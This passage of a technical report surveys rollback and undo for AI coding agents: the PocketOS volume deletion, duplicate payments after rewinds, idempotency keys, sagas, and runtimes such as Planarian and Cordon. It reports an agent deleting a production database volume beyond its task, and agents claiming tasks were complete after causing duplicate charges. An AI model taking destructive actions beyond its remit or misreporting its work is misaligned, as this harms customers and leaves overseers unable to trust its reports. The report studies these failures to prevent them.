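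Crane restored that copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were missing from its database, although Stripe was still billing them.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Monday, April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced. Railway keeps a second set of backups at another site in case of fires or hardware failures, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got all its data back.

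Crane and Abdelwahab explain the loss of the ordinary backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. According to Abdelwahab, the request also triggered a deletion of the backup records, which made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. Which explanation is right affects how close PocketOS came to losing the data permanently, but under either one, Crane couldn't restore a recent backup during those three days.

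Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume, but the programming interface the agent used did not. Railway's staff knew about this difference. Less than two weeks earlier, an employee had replied to a user who asked for help with another volume deleted through the same interface, saying in *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

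After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now delays deleting backups too. That would have let Crane recover his data in minutes. But if an agent deletes a rarely used volume on a Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday, the 48 hours will have passed.

Railway also offers tokens that work only in a single project or environment. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have stopped the agent from deleting the production volume. It is safer to keep a backup with another provider, under a password that isn't on any machine the agent uses. Railway recommends in its documentation that users export the database regularly for this purpose, in addition to using its built-in backups.

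Railway's 48-hour delay and emergency copies are not meant for data deleted inside a running database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a user who had deleted a set of tables with a database command asked Railway for the same rescue PocketOS had received. The reply was that the situations were very different. PocketOS had lost a volume, which is part of Railway's infrastructure, while this user's volume was still there and PostgreSQL had carried out a valid command.

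The three deleted accounts in the sample session are a loss of this second kind. On Railway, the developer could recover them from a scheduled backup or with a point-in-time restore, but only if one of these features was on before the agent started work.

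## When the agent is rolled back but outside services are not

A provider can often restore deleted database rows, but no rollback can unsend the email or reverse the $50 charge in the sample session. Rolling back the agent can also cause more damage, because an agent with no record of the charge may repeat it.

### The output commit problem

Researchers studied this problem decades ago in programs made up of several processes that exchange messages. If process A sends a message to process B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it saved before sending, B has a message that A has no record of sending. Elnozahy and colleagues call this combination inconsistent, because it could never arise in a run without failures. To fix it, the system has to roll B back to a point before the message arrived. If B sent a message to process C after that point, C has to go back too. In the worst case, called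 the domino effect, this continues until every process is back at the start.

This remedy works only if the receiver can roll back. Elnozahy and colleagues call everything that can't "the outside world", which for a coding agent includes payment processors and customers. Before a system sends a message to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state it was in when it sent the message, whatever fails later. This requirement is called the output commit problem.

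A system can meet the requirement by saving a checkpoint before each output, but this is slow when outputs are frequent. It can instead log every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message. After a crash, the process starts from an older checkpoint and uses the log to repeat the same steps, which brings it to a state consistent with the outputs it has already sent.

This works only if the process behaves the same way whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same events. A language model often doesn't, so the harness would have to log the model's replies and the tool results too. Crab does something similar when it restarts an agent after a crash.

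Rewinding on purpose is harder than recovering from a crash. After a crash, the goal is to return to where the process was, with the charge made and recorded. A user who rewinds wants to return to a point before the charge and continue differently, which is what the older protocols try to avoid. The payment processor then still has a record of a charge that is missing from the agent's state, and the developer can't roll back the processor to match.

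### How a restored agent repeats itself

In a variation on the sample session, the developer uses a separate prompt to ask for the last two actions, which are to email the customer about the billing error and then charge the $50 still owed. The agent does both but also rewrites a file badly in the same turn. The developer rewinds the code and the conversation to just before that prompt and sends it again.

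The model now receives a request to email the customer and charge the card, and nothing in the conversation shows that either has already happened. It reasonably tries to do both, so the customer gets a second email and possibly a second charge.

After a rollback, the agent's second attempt will probably differ slightly from its first, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. The email may have a new subject line, and the charge may have a different description or reference number. Even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences in the graphics chips that run a model can change its output, according to *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A server can easily recognize a repeated request from a conventional program, which can send exactly the same data, but an agent's reworded request looks like a new one.

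If the developer restores only the files, the conversation still contains the charge and its result, so the model can take them into account. The danger comes from restoring the conversation or a virtual machine snapshot that includes the agent.

### A $50 charge with the same key and with a new one

Payment services have a standard defense against accidental repeats: the program sending a request attaches an idempotency key, which identifies the operation. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe saves its response to the first request with a given key. If another request arrives with the same key, Stripe returns the saved response without performing the operation again.

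Whether a restored agent charges the customer twice can therefore depend on a short piece of text.

| Step | The agent reuses the key | The agent makes a new key |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a $50 charge | With key `order-1042`; the processor charges $50 and saves its response | With key `a81f`; the processor charges $50 and saves its response |
| The developer rewinds the agent | The charge stands | The charge stands |
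| The agent requests the $50 charge again | With key `order-1042`; the processor returns the saved response | With key `c37e`; the processor finds no earlier request with this key and charges another $50 |
| Total charged | $50 | $100 |

With the new key, nothing fails. The processor has two valid requests under two keys, and its records show two ordinary payments.

An idempotency key can prevent a duplicate charge after a rollback only if the key survives the rollback. If the model makes one up while preparing the charge, the key is part of the conversation and disappears in the rewind. Stripe's libraries can create keys automatically for their own retries, but for a program that retries across restarts, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises the developer to generate a key, store it and send it with every attempt. With an agent, the key also has to be stored somewhere the checkpoint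 doesn't restore. If the agent saves it in a new project file, restoring the project can delete that file.

It's safer to derive the key from something that exists independently of the agent. Stripe suggests a shopping cart ID, and the order number in the table would also work. The restored agent doesn't have to remember anything, as long as the harness or the payment tool always builds the key from the order number.

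Even with a stable key, Stripe returns an error if the new request's parameters differ from the original's, so a reworded description could be enough to cause one. The customer has still paid only $50, but the agent may take the error for a technical fault and try again with a new key. Stripe tells developers not to send a changed request under a new key until they have established that the original didn't succeed and isn't still running, but a restored agent doesn't know that there was an original.

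In version 1 of its API, Stripe may also delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. If the developer rewinds on Monday to a checkpoint from Friday, retrying with even the original key may charge the customer again, for a total of $100. Stripe advises against retrying an unresolved payment more than 24 hours old with any key. The developer should instead look up the payment in Stripe's dashboard and contact support if the outcome is still unclear.

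### Ten restored runs and ten duplicates

Zheng and colleagues tested the problem in March 2026 with Claude Code's checkpoint feature. They used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, instead of an Anthropic model. The bank was a simulated service that the agent called through MCP, and it rejected a transfer if it had already processed one with the same reference number. The researchers put the checkpoint just before the transfer.

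The agent made a duplicate transfer in all 10 runs with a restore, because it wrote a new reference number each time. It made no duplicate transfers in the 10 runs without a restore.

The comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicate payments, but an uninterrupted agent had little reason to pay twice. Adding restored runs in which the harness kept the original reference number would have been more informative. Duplicates in ten out of ten restored runs are also compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, and a different model might check the account history before paying. The experiment shows that a restore can easily lead to duplicate payments, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

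A restore can also revive an approval that the agent has already used.

The researchers also collected public reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks and tools. They counted at least 45 issues, grouped here by their main finding for each product.

| Main finding | Products and number of issues |
|---|---|
| A tool runs again when a session resumes or after the user approves a call | LangGraph (at least 8), Claude Code (5) |
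| An agent, step or tool runs more than once, or repeats its work | CrewAI (5), AutoGen (3), OpenAI Agents (3), LiveKit (2), OpenHands (1), Vercel AI (1) |
| A repeated incoming message or retry triggers the work again | OpenClaw (6), n8n (3) |
| A rewind leaves outside systems unchanged, or an undo affects other agents' work | Google's Agent Development Kit (4), Cursor (4) |

Many of these cases don't involve a checkpoint. In n8n, for example, ordinary retries led to repeated charges, and LiveKit called tools twice because it started preparing replies early. The counts also depend on how many people use each product and report bugs. Still, Zheng and colleagues found no framework that ensures a tool's action takes effect exactly once. A maintainer of LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, confirmed that it can rerun steps and said the design made this difficult to fix.

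The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and log every action that can't be undone. After a restore, a second language model would compare the amount and recipient in each new call with those in the log, ignoring details such as timestamps and request numbers. If the call matched an earlier one, ACRFence would return the recorded response without contacting the service. If the recipient or another important detail had changed, it would block the call, show the earlier action and require an explicit decision to start a new branch of work.

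In the sample session, the restored agent would request the $50 charge again and receive the original receipt. This approach suits deliberate rewinds better than strict replay does, because the agent can still act differently after the restore.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built ACRFence, so the comparison is untested. They acknowledge that the second model could misclassify calls or be deceived. For example, a customer may owe $50 twice, for two orders. If the system took the second charge for a repeat, it would report a payment that never happened.

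### When only the confirmation is lost

An agent can also charge a card twice without being rolled back. If the connection fails after the processor charges the card but before the reply arrives, the agent receives an error for a payment that succeeded and may retry it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this case in October but left out checkpoint recovery because a test harness can't take a snapshot of a remote payment or cloud service.

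The main study used 12 simulated workflows, including a subscription renewal, a wire transfer, a database migration and an urgent page to an engineer. The researchers ran each trial twice from the same starting conditions, once with everything working and once with the harness discarding the service's confirmation after the service had carried out the action. Comparing the two runs shows whether an agent failed because it couldn't recover from the lost confirmation or because it couldn't do the task anyway.

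Across 2,880 pairs, the agents succeeded in 83.54% of the fault-free runs. When the fault-free run in a pair succeeded, the agent recovered from the lost confirmation in the other run only 46.72% of the time. A recovery counted only if the task was complete and nothing had happened twice.

| Recovery method | Recovered, among capable runs | Trials with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry, up to three times after any error | 42.77% | 53.33% |
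| Retry with idempotency keys | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Retry with a local log of attempted actions | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The keys seem to have helped little. The harness attached one to every call that changed something, but only three of the 12 endpoints (the parts of a service that each handle one kind of request) supported them. Those three produced no duplicates, and the agents recovered in every capable run. Three more were safe for other reasons. Git, for instance, refuses to create a second tag with the same name. The remaining six ignored the keys and accounted for all 436 duplicates. With only 12 workflows, the overall advantage of keys over plain retry wasn't statistically significant.

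The local log did little better than plain retry because it recorded only the agent's side. It could show that the agent had requested a renewal, but not whether the service had completed it.

The two models in the main study, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, are small and old. Sah and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The commercial models completed 79.20% of the runs without a fault, but with plain retry they recovered in only 21.48% of capable runs. Duplicates occurred in 65.62% of Gemini's plain-retry trials and 51.25% of GLM's.

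In the most useful added test, all 12 endpoints accepted keys. With the same two commercial models, recovery rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, and none of the 960 trials produced a duplicate. Most of the 21 remaining failures came from invalid model responses before the agent had called any tool.

Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. When the connection failed before the service had done anything, plain retry recovered 78.44% of the commercial models' capable runs, with no duplicates among them. When the fault occurred halfway through a multi-step operation, neither plain retry nor keys recovered any runs in the four workflows tested. A key stops one call from taking effect twice but doesn't repair a half-finished series of changes.

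These duplicate rates depend heavily on the retry rule, which sends the call again after any error. A capable model can cause fewer duplicates if the harness lets it investigate before retrying. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on six simulated services over 25,930 runs. After a lost confirmation, the six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. They usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again. When a harness retried automatically without telling the model, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

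Checking before retrying doesn't help if the original request is still on its way. If the agent requests a charge and gets a timeout, it may check the list of charges ten seconds later, find nothing and send the request again. The original then goes through after 90 seconds, and the customer pays twice, for a total of $100. In this situation, the same strong models caused duplicates in 56% of runs.

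Waiting longer before checking works if the delay is short and has a known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84%. Li also proves that without a known limit on the delay, no method based only on checking can both finish the task and rule out duplicates.

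Keys solve this too, because the original request, arriving late, has the same identifier as the retry, so only one takes effect. When Li made every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% across four models. The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults without being told to.

The remaining duplicates after delayed requests came from missing or changed keys. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no key, 68% caused one. In two retries the agent invented a new key, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both caused a duplicate. A restored agent that creates its own key is likely to cause duplicates in the same way.

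Neither study rewound an agent. The strong models checked because they had just seen an error, but a rewind removes both the error and the earlier attempt from the conversation, so nothing prompts the agent to check. Its final report may not reveal a duplicate either. In Li's study, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which it had caused a duplicate.

The developer can restore some of that advantage by explicitly asking for a check. Each task in Li's tests ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, the share of runs with duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for the faults that a check could resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

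### What the frameworks tell developers

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a rewind function for agents built with it. If a session contains requests A, B and C, rewinding B undoes B and C. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the function restores the session's own data and files, but not data that belongs to the user or the whole app. It doesn't manage external systems, so if a tool has changed one, the developer is responsible for restoring it.

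ADK keeps the undone requests, including the record of the $50 charge, in its log, where a developer can still read them. But it doesn't send them to the model, which "effectively forgets" them. A developer could write a small program that finds the payments and messages among the undone requests after each rewind and adds a note about them to the agent's next prompt.

LangGraph can return to an earlier checkpoint and rerun the later steps. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns in *Use time-travel* that this repeats model calls and API requests, and that the results may differ. If the developer has placed a pause for human input before the charge, LangGraph pauses there again. Someone can then notice that the customer has already paid, if they check the payment processor's records and not just the agent's request.

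Resuming an interrupted LangGraph workflow can also repeat work, because the program restarts from a point before the line where it stopped and reruns the steps in between. LangChain therefore tells developers to wrap API calls and other side effects in separate units called tasks.

AWS's software for long-running workflows reruns an interrupted step by default, which is fine for reading data or for a call with an idempotency key. For charging a card or sending a text message, AWS recommends a setting that attempts the step at most once, combined with no retries. A $50 charge then goes through once or not at all. If the interruption came before the request went out, the shop has to notice the missing payment and collect it later.

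The same boundary appears in research on agent memory. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on ADK that saves a version of an agent's long-term memory after every change and lets the user return to one by describing it. The system doesn't try to undo effects on outside services. Returning to an earlier version can remove more of the agent's memory than a session rewind does, including notes about payments that it saved for later sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that led to it, so that someone who finds a bad record can also find the payments and messages that resulted from it.

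Even with this documentation, developers still need to check outside services by hand after a rewind. Before letting the agent continue, the developer in the sample session should check the mail provider's list of sent messages and the processor's list of payments for anything dated after the checkpoint. The developer can then begin the next prompt by telling the agent that the customer has received the email and paid the $50, and that it should not send the email or charge the customer again. If the charge was a mistake, the developer can issue a refund as a compensating action.

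## Runtimes that undo remote actions with compensating ones

A developer can refund an unwanted charge by hand. A runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions, could do so automatically during a rollback, but only if it had recorded the charge and had an action to counteract it. Researchers have proposed several such runtimes since 2024, and most borrow from a database technique of the 1980s.

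### Sagas

A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database may keep other programs away from the data until the transaction finishes. That's fine for a few milliseconds, but a transaction that lasts an hour can hold up the other programs. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, each of which takes effect immediately. If the sequence can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions for the steps that have already taken effect.

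Suppose the web shop's software sells the last mug in stock in three steps.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the mug | Release the reservation |
| 2 | Charge the customer $50 | Refund $50 |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the courier |

If step 3 fails, the software refunds the $50 and then releases the mug. It doesn't cancel the courier, because a failed transaction leaves nothing to undo. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, if a program creates a customer account and then adds an order to it, the software has to delete the order first, since the database may not allow an account that still has orders to be deleted.

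Other people can see each step as soon as it takes effect. While the mug was reserved, another customer may have seen "sold out" and bought one elsewhere. Releasing the reservation puts the mug back on sale, but the shop has still lost that customer.

Skipping the failed step is also safe only if it really failed. After a timeout, the software has to check whether the courier booking went through, or send a cancellation that is harmless if there is no booking.

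### Undo for actions that a model chooses

A programmer writing an ordinary saga knows the steps in advance and can write a compensating action for each. A language model chooses its steps as it goes, so the runtime needs a way to undo whatever the model does.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe GoEx, a runtime that lets the model act first and lets the user undo the action afterward. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to review the code beforehand. For calls to web services, GoEx keeps a table that pairs actions with their reverse calls. If an action isn't in the table, GoEx prompts the model to write the reverse call, and later records whether it worked.

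Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no guarantee. They aim to let the model be wrong "at most once", after which the table contains the result. One failure is tolerable for a calendar entry but not for a $5,000 payment. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the actions in it.

To undo an action, a runtime needs both the right reverse call and the right arguments. Deleting a Slack message reverses sending one, but if the delete call takes the number of messages to delete, the wrong number could remove other messages too.

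For databases, GoEx can have the model write a reverse statement from the original statement and a description of the database's structure. The model can reverse "add $10 to every price" by subtracting $10, but it can't reverse "set every price to $20" because neither the statement nor the structure contains the old prices. GoEx tests each pair of statements on a small dummy database, which may expose the problem. But the model also creates that database, so it may reflect the same misunderstanding.

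GoEx can instead leave the database transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it. The database reliably reverses the change if the user cancels, but other users may have to wait while the transaction is open.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents that work on a shared plan. If one agent can't book a flight, the system reverses the related hotel and train bookings. It records which steps depend on which so it can work out what a failure affects. Separate agents also check the work at important points, because models often miss their own errors.

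The examples in *SagaLLM* include planning a Thanksgiving dinner and coordinating travel to a wedding. These test whether agents can keep a plan consistent when circumstances change, which is easier than reversing a real booking. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that the design assumes that compensating actions exist and that the system can reconstruct the original state. That assumption fails when an action has an irreversible outside effect.

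*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command shell that accepts requests in ordinary language. For remote calls, it suggests that a service's developers write an undo routine for each operation. Each response would include an "undo context" with the information needed to start the undo and any limits on it, such as a deadline.

Services often call other services, so a service would have to combine the undo contexts of the services it calls. Suppose a shop's order service uses a payment processor that accepts cancellations for 24 hours and a courier that accepts them until 5 p.m. today. The order service would give 5 p.m. as the deadline for undoing the whole order.

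Some undo routines would only partly reverse an action. For example, a cloud provider might let the agent shut down a server it rented by mistake but still charge for it. Other operations would have no undo, and an undo context that arrives with the response, after the operation has run, comes too late to warn anyone. Gyawali and colleagues separately propose asking the user before calls to outside services. Their undo ideas also depend on service providers adopting them, whereas a runtime that saves the old data itself can work with existing services.

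### A snapshot and rollback in Planarian

Planarian, which Guo and colleagues presented in September 2026, combines sandbox snapshots with compensating actions for remote services. The agent's commands run in a container, and its MCP calls go through a state proxy between the harness and the real MCP server. The proxy forwards each supported request and records how to undo it.

Planarian calls a saved point a statepoint. The user, the harness or the agent can request one between tool calls. Planarian then takes these steps:

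1. It waits for running commands and MCP calls to finish, and holds back new ones.
2. It freezes the processes in the sandbox.
3. It saves their memory with CRIU and the files with ZFS.
4. It records the current position in the log of MCP calls.
5. It unfreezes the sandbox and, if every part succeeded, marks the statepoint as valid.

For a remote service without its own snapshots, the statepoint contains only a position in the log. If the agent has made 12 MCP calls so far, Planarian records 12 and copies nothing from the remote database. This keeps the statepoint small, but Planarian can return to it only by undoing the later calls one at a time.

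Suppose the agent makes five more MCP calls, changes some files and then rolls back to the statepoint:

1. Planarian stops the sandbox.
2. The proxy runs the compensating actions for calls 17, 16, 15, 14 and 13, in that order.
3. Planarian restores the files.
4. It restores the processes last, so that none of them runs while the files and remote data are still changing.
5. It gives the harness a notice for the model, which says that a rollback has taken place, describes the restored state and summarizes what happened in earlier attempts from that point.

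Planarian keeps the full conversation, so the model can still see what it tried and why that failed. The notice adds that the resulting changes no longer exist. This avoids the problem in Claude Code and similar tools, where rewinding the conversation can remove all record of a payment. The notice helps only if the harness adds it to the conversation and the model takes it into account.

Planarian can also start a second sandbox from a statepoint, so an agent can try two approaches at once. But the second sandbox can't use the proxy if the remote service supports only compensation, because both attempts would change the same data. The attempts need separate versions of the database, such as Neon branches.

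### Undoing changes to a three-row table

When an agent changes a database through Planarian, the proxy saves the old values itself, so it doesn't need a model to write the statement that undoes the change.

| Invoice | Customer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | $40 |
| 2 | Ben | $50 |
| 3 | Cleo | $60 |

After taking a statepoint, the agent sends a statement that adds $10 to invoices 2 and 3. The proxy expands it into three operations:

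1. Copy the old versions of the rows, with the amounts $50 and $60.
2. Run the agent's statement, which changes the amounts to $60 and $70.
3. Record the keys of the changed rows, 2 and 3.

The database carries out all three in one transaction. If the connection fails halfway through, the database cancels everything so that it doesn't end up with new amounts and no record of the old ones.

The agent then inserts invoice 4, which charges Dev $20. This row has no old version to copy, but the proxy records its key, 4.

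During a rollback, the proxy first undoes the insertion by deleting the row with key 4. It then undoes the update by writing the saved amounts back.

| Invoice | At the statepoint | After the update | After the insertion | Insertion undone | Update undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 2 | $50 | $60 | $60 | $60 | $50 |
| 3 | $60 | $70 | $70 | $70 | $60 |
| 4 | None | None | $20 | None | None |

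The order matters most when the agent has changed the same row twice. If the agent raises Ben's invoice from $50 to $60 and then to $75, the proxy saves $50 before the first change and $60 before the second. Undoing the latest change first restores $60 and then $50, which is correct. In the opposite order, the invoice would end up at $60, and Ben would owe $10 too much.

The table now has the same contents as at the statepoint, but deleting a row doesn't turn back PostgreSQL's counter, so the next invoice will normally be number 5. Guo and colleagues describe the result as "logically equivalent" to the earlier state. That's good enough for most programs, though a bookkeeper may ask about the missing invoice number.

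A lost connection can still leave a change without a compensating action in the proxy's log. The proxy adds the action after the statement succeeds, so the entry may be missing if the database completes the transaction but its reply never arrives. The saved rows would still be in the database, because the same transaction stored them, but someone might have to find them and undo the change by hand.

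### When someone else edits a row

Now suppose that after the agent's update, the developer's colleague takes $5 off Cleo's invoice. The rollback then goes wrong without producing an error.

| Event | Cleo's invoice |
|---|---|
| The developer takes a statepoint | $60 |
| The agent adds $10 | $70 |
| The colleague takes off $5 | $65 |
| The proxy writes the saved amount back | $60 |

The colleague's discount has disappeared, and the proxy can't work out the correct amount from the table. The invoice should be $55 if the colleague meant to give Cleo $5 off the proper price, but it should stay at $65 if the two of them agreed on that total.

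Undoing an insertion can cause the same kind of loss. If the colleague marks Dev's invoice as paid before the rollback, deleting the row also deletes the paid status. If the shop stores payments in another table that refers to the invoice, the database may block the deletion, causing the compensating action to fail.

Guo and colleagues guarantee consistency only if other tenants don't change the data that the agent can read or write. In a hosted service, a tenant is usually a separate customer, such as another company. But the colleague, the shop's website and its nightly billing program all belong to the same tenant as the agent. The proxy processes the agent's MCP requests one at a time, but the website's requests don't go through it.

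The proxy can therefore undo a change safely only if nobody except the agent can change the affected rows until the rollback is complete. Separation between companies alone does not guarantee this. A developer can arrange exclusive write access for a test database, but rarely for the live tables of a busy shop.

The proxy could catch some conflicts by saving the new values as well as the old ones. Before undoing the update, it would compare Cleo's current amount, $65, with the $70 the agent wrote. Since they differ, it could stop and ask the developer what to do. After an update, Planarian records only the keys of the changed rows, which isn't enough for this comparison.

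### What the evaluation measured

Guo and colleagues measured how much time Planarian adds by recording the tool calls of agents using GPT-5.6-luna and replaying them with and without Planarian. They also tested full snapshots, which save all process memory each time instead of only what has changed.

| Tasks | Number | Time added by Planarian | Time added by full snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| System administration, from Terminal-Bench | 9 | 1% | 20% |
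| Software builds and configuration, from DevOps-Gym | 16 | Less than 3% | 59% |
| PostgreSQL changes through MCP, from BIRD-Interact | 50 | 3% | Not tested |

Only the 50 database tasks tested compensating actions. Planarian took a statepoint after each request and rolled back both the sandbox and the database. Requests took 1.3 times as long because of the extra SQL, but they were so short that this added less than 0.3% to the total time. The rest of the added time came from the rollbacks and from snapshots that Planarian couldn't take while the agent waited for the model.

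These results suggest that saving old rows adds little time to ordinary changes. A statement that updates a million rows would be slower, because the proxy has to copy them first. The tests measured speed and did not cover how well Planarian works when a second person edits the same data.

In the paper's test on the video game *Super Mario*, an agent with Planarian scored 15 times as many points in 100 steps as an agent without it. When Mario died, the model could go back to an earlier statepoint and try something else instead of starting over. The same feature raised scores by a factor of 1.4 in *Flappy Bird* and in a simplified version of *Minecraft*.

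The 15-fold score measures exploration. The agent got further because it could retry difficult parts of the game many times, and failing there had no real-world consequences. The result therefore doesn't show how well Planarian recovers from a deleted customer account or a mistaken payment. Some of the improvement may also come from a side effect of the snapshots on the game's timing. In a control test where Planarian took snapshots but the agent couldn't roll back, the agent scored higher than without Planarian but lower than with rollback.

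### What the prototype refuses to do

Planarian's proxy can undo only SQL operations sent to a database's MCP server. If it can't make a request reversible, it rejects the request before anything happens. This is a sensible default because the user can see that a call failed, but may not notice that an action can't be undone until someone needs to reverse it. But it also means the agent can't finish a task that includes sending an email.

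Supporting another service requires new code, because the proxy has to save different information and call different operations for each one. To undo a change to a calendar event, it would have to save the old time, place and guest list before the change, and deal with the notifications the calendar sends when the proxy restores them.

Many MCP tools take irreversible actions, so nobody can write compensating code for them. A complete version of the proxy would still have to reject these calls or ask someone to approve them with no way to undo them.

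The proxy can't reject a request that doesn't pass through it, such as the `curl` command the PocketOS agent used to delete a production volume. Developers who rely on Planarian should therefore give the database password to the proxy, keep it out of the sandbox, and block network access the agent doesn't need.

### Where compensation fails

Even when a service has a suitable reverse operation, the runtime may not be allowed to use it. An access token might permit charges but not refunds. Patil and colleagues note that undoing actions is easier with full control of a file system or database than with an account on a service such as Gmail. A runtime can sometimes get around this by preparing in advance, such as by saving a copy of an email before deleting it.

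Permissions can also change between the action and the undo. A developer who sees an agent misbehaving may revoke its token at once, which is usually right. But if the runtime uses the same token for its compensating actions, it can no longer undo the damage. *Always-On Agents* lists rollback after the original permission has lapsed as an open problem and reports finding no benchmark that tests it. One solution is to give the runtime a separate token that permits only the reverse operations and that the agent can't access.

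Deadlines are a problem for agents that work unattended. If a courier accepts cancellations for two hours after booking and an agent books a delivery at midnight, a developer who reads the log at 8 a.m. is six hours too late to cancel. A runtime that records the deadline, as NaSh proposes, could also warn the developer before it passes or require approval to continue past it.

A compensating action can also fail partway through. If the runtime loses the confirmation of a refund and retries, the customer may receive the money twice. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, therefore recommends making each step safe to repeat. It also recommends protecting the information needed for the undo and monitoring the undo's progress. If the runtime crashes after three of five compensating actions, it should be able to continue with the fourth.

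Sometimes repeating the compensating action doesn't help. In the mug example, the payment processor might reject the refund because the customer has closed the card account. If the software stops there, the last mug stays reserved for an order that nobody will deliver. If it continues and releases the mug, the shop can sell it to someone else, but the first customer has paid for nothing. Either way, a person should take over and find another way to return the money.

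Other people may also act before the undo starts. Suppose an agent changes the price of a $50 item to $5 for ten minutes, and three customers buy it. The proxy can restore the old price, but the three orders remain, and the shop's owner has to decide whether to honor them at $5 or cancel them and explain why. Microsoft warns that a compensating transaction doesn't necessarily return the data to its original state.

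There is little research on how often such recoveries succeed. *Always-On Agents* found only 27 works with any form of rollback among 435, all from 2025 or later. Even in 2026, they made up only 9.5% of that year's works. These figures aren't limited to coding agents and don't come from a complete census. But the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, so a failure to look for it doesn't fully explain the low number.

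Not all 27 systems can undo an action on an outside service, such as a payment. The count also includes systems that can only restore an agent's own stored facts or reverse a partly completed workflow, and undoing outside actions is the rarest of the three abilities. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after data had become corrupted, or what it cost.

### The sample session in Planarian

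For this comparison, the project and the settings file are inside Planarian's sandbox. The developer routed the agent's database, email and payment tools through the proxy, took a statepoint before the session, and now rolls back to it.

| Effect | Result with Planarian |
|---|---|
| 1. `app.py` | Restored |
| 2. File changed by `sed -i` | Restored |
| 3. Ignored data file deleted by `rm` | Restored |
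| 4. Settings file in the home directory | Restored |
| 5. Development server | Gone, as it was before the session |
| 6. Rows in the hosted database | Restored, if nobody else has changed the affected data |
| 7. Email | Never sent, because the proxy rejects the request |
| 8. Card charge | Never made, because the proxy rejects the request |

Planarian's main improvement over a virtual machine snapshot is that it can restore the three deleted database rows. It also does less damage than restoring the whole database to an earlier time, because the proxy puts back only the rows the agent deleted and leaves newer orders alone. If a customer has registered again, restoring the old row can still cause a conflict, just as copying the account back by hand can.

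The email and the charge cause no harm, but the agent hasn't finished the job. The developer can do both by hand, or connect the mail and payment tools without the proxy. Without the proxy, the agent can use the tools freely, but a later rollback will reverse neither the email nor the charge.

A future version of the proxy could support the payment service by saving the identifier of the $50 charge and, during a rollback, requesting a refund with an idempotency key based on that identifier. The email has no equivalent of a refund, so it's better to delay sending it until someone has checked it. Systems such as Cordon delay some of an agent's actions for this reason.

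## Runtimes that hold back or stop actions that cannot be undone

Because no one can recall an email after a customer has read it, some research runtimes hold an agent's outgoing actions while it works through a whole task, and release them only after a check. Until then, the runtime can cancel an email without affecting the customer. Holding actions this way lets the agent handle the emails that Planarian, by Guo and colleagues, has to reject.

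### Cordon: prepare, validate, then commit or abort

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a runtime that treats a task as one unit, called a semantic transaction. Cordon sits at the point where the harness passes on tool calls, so it has the exact arguments of each call before anything happens. A task goes through three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Cordon applies file changes to a shadow copy of the project, much like staging in YoloFS. Messages and calls to outside services go into a list called the effect outbox, where they wait.
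2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the file changes and the waiting actions together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and a set of rules.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the approved changes into the real project and sends the waiting actions. Otherwise, it discards the shadow copy and cancels the actions.

Checking all the calls together can reveal problems that no single call shows. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains an access key, summarizes the log and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but Cordon records which results the agent derived from which, so it can trace the message back to the log and block the message. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key could miss it if the agent had encoded or reworded it.

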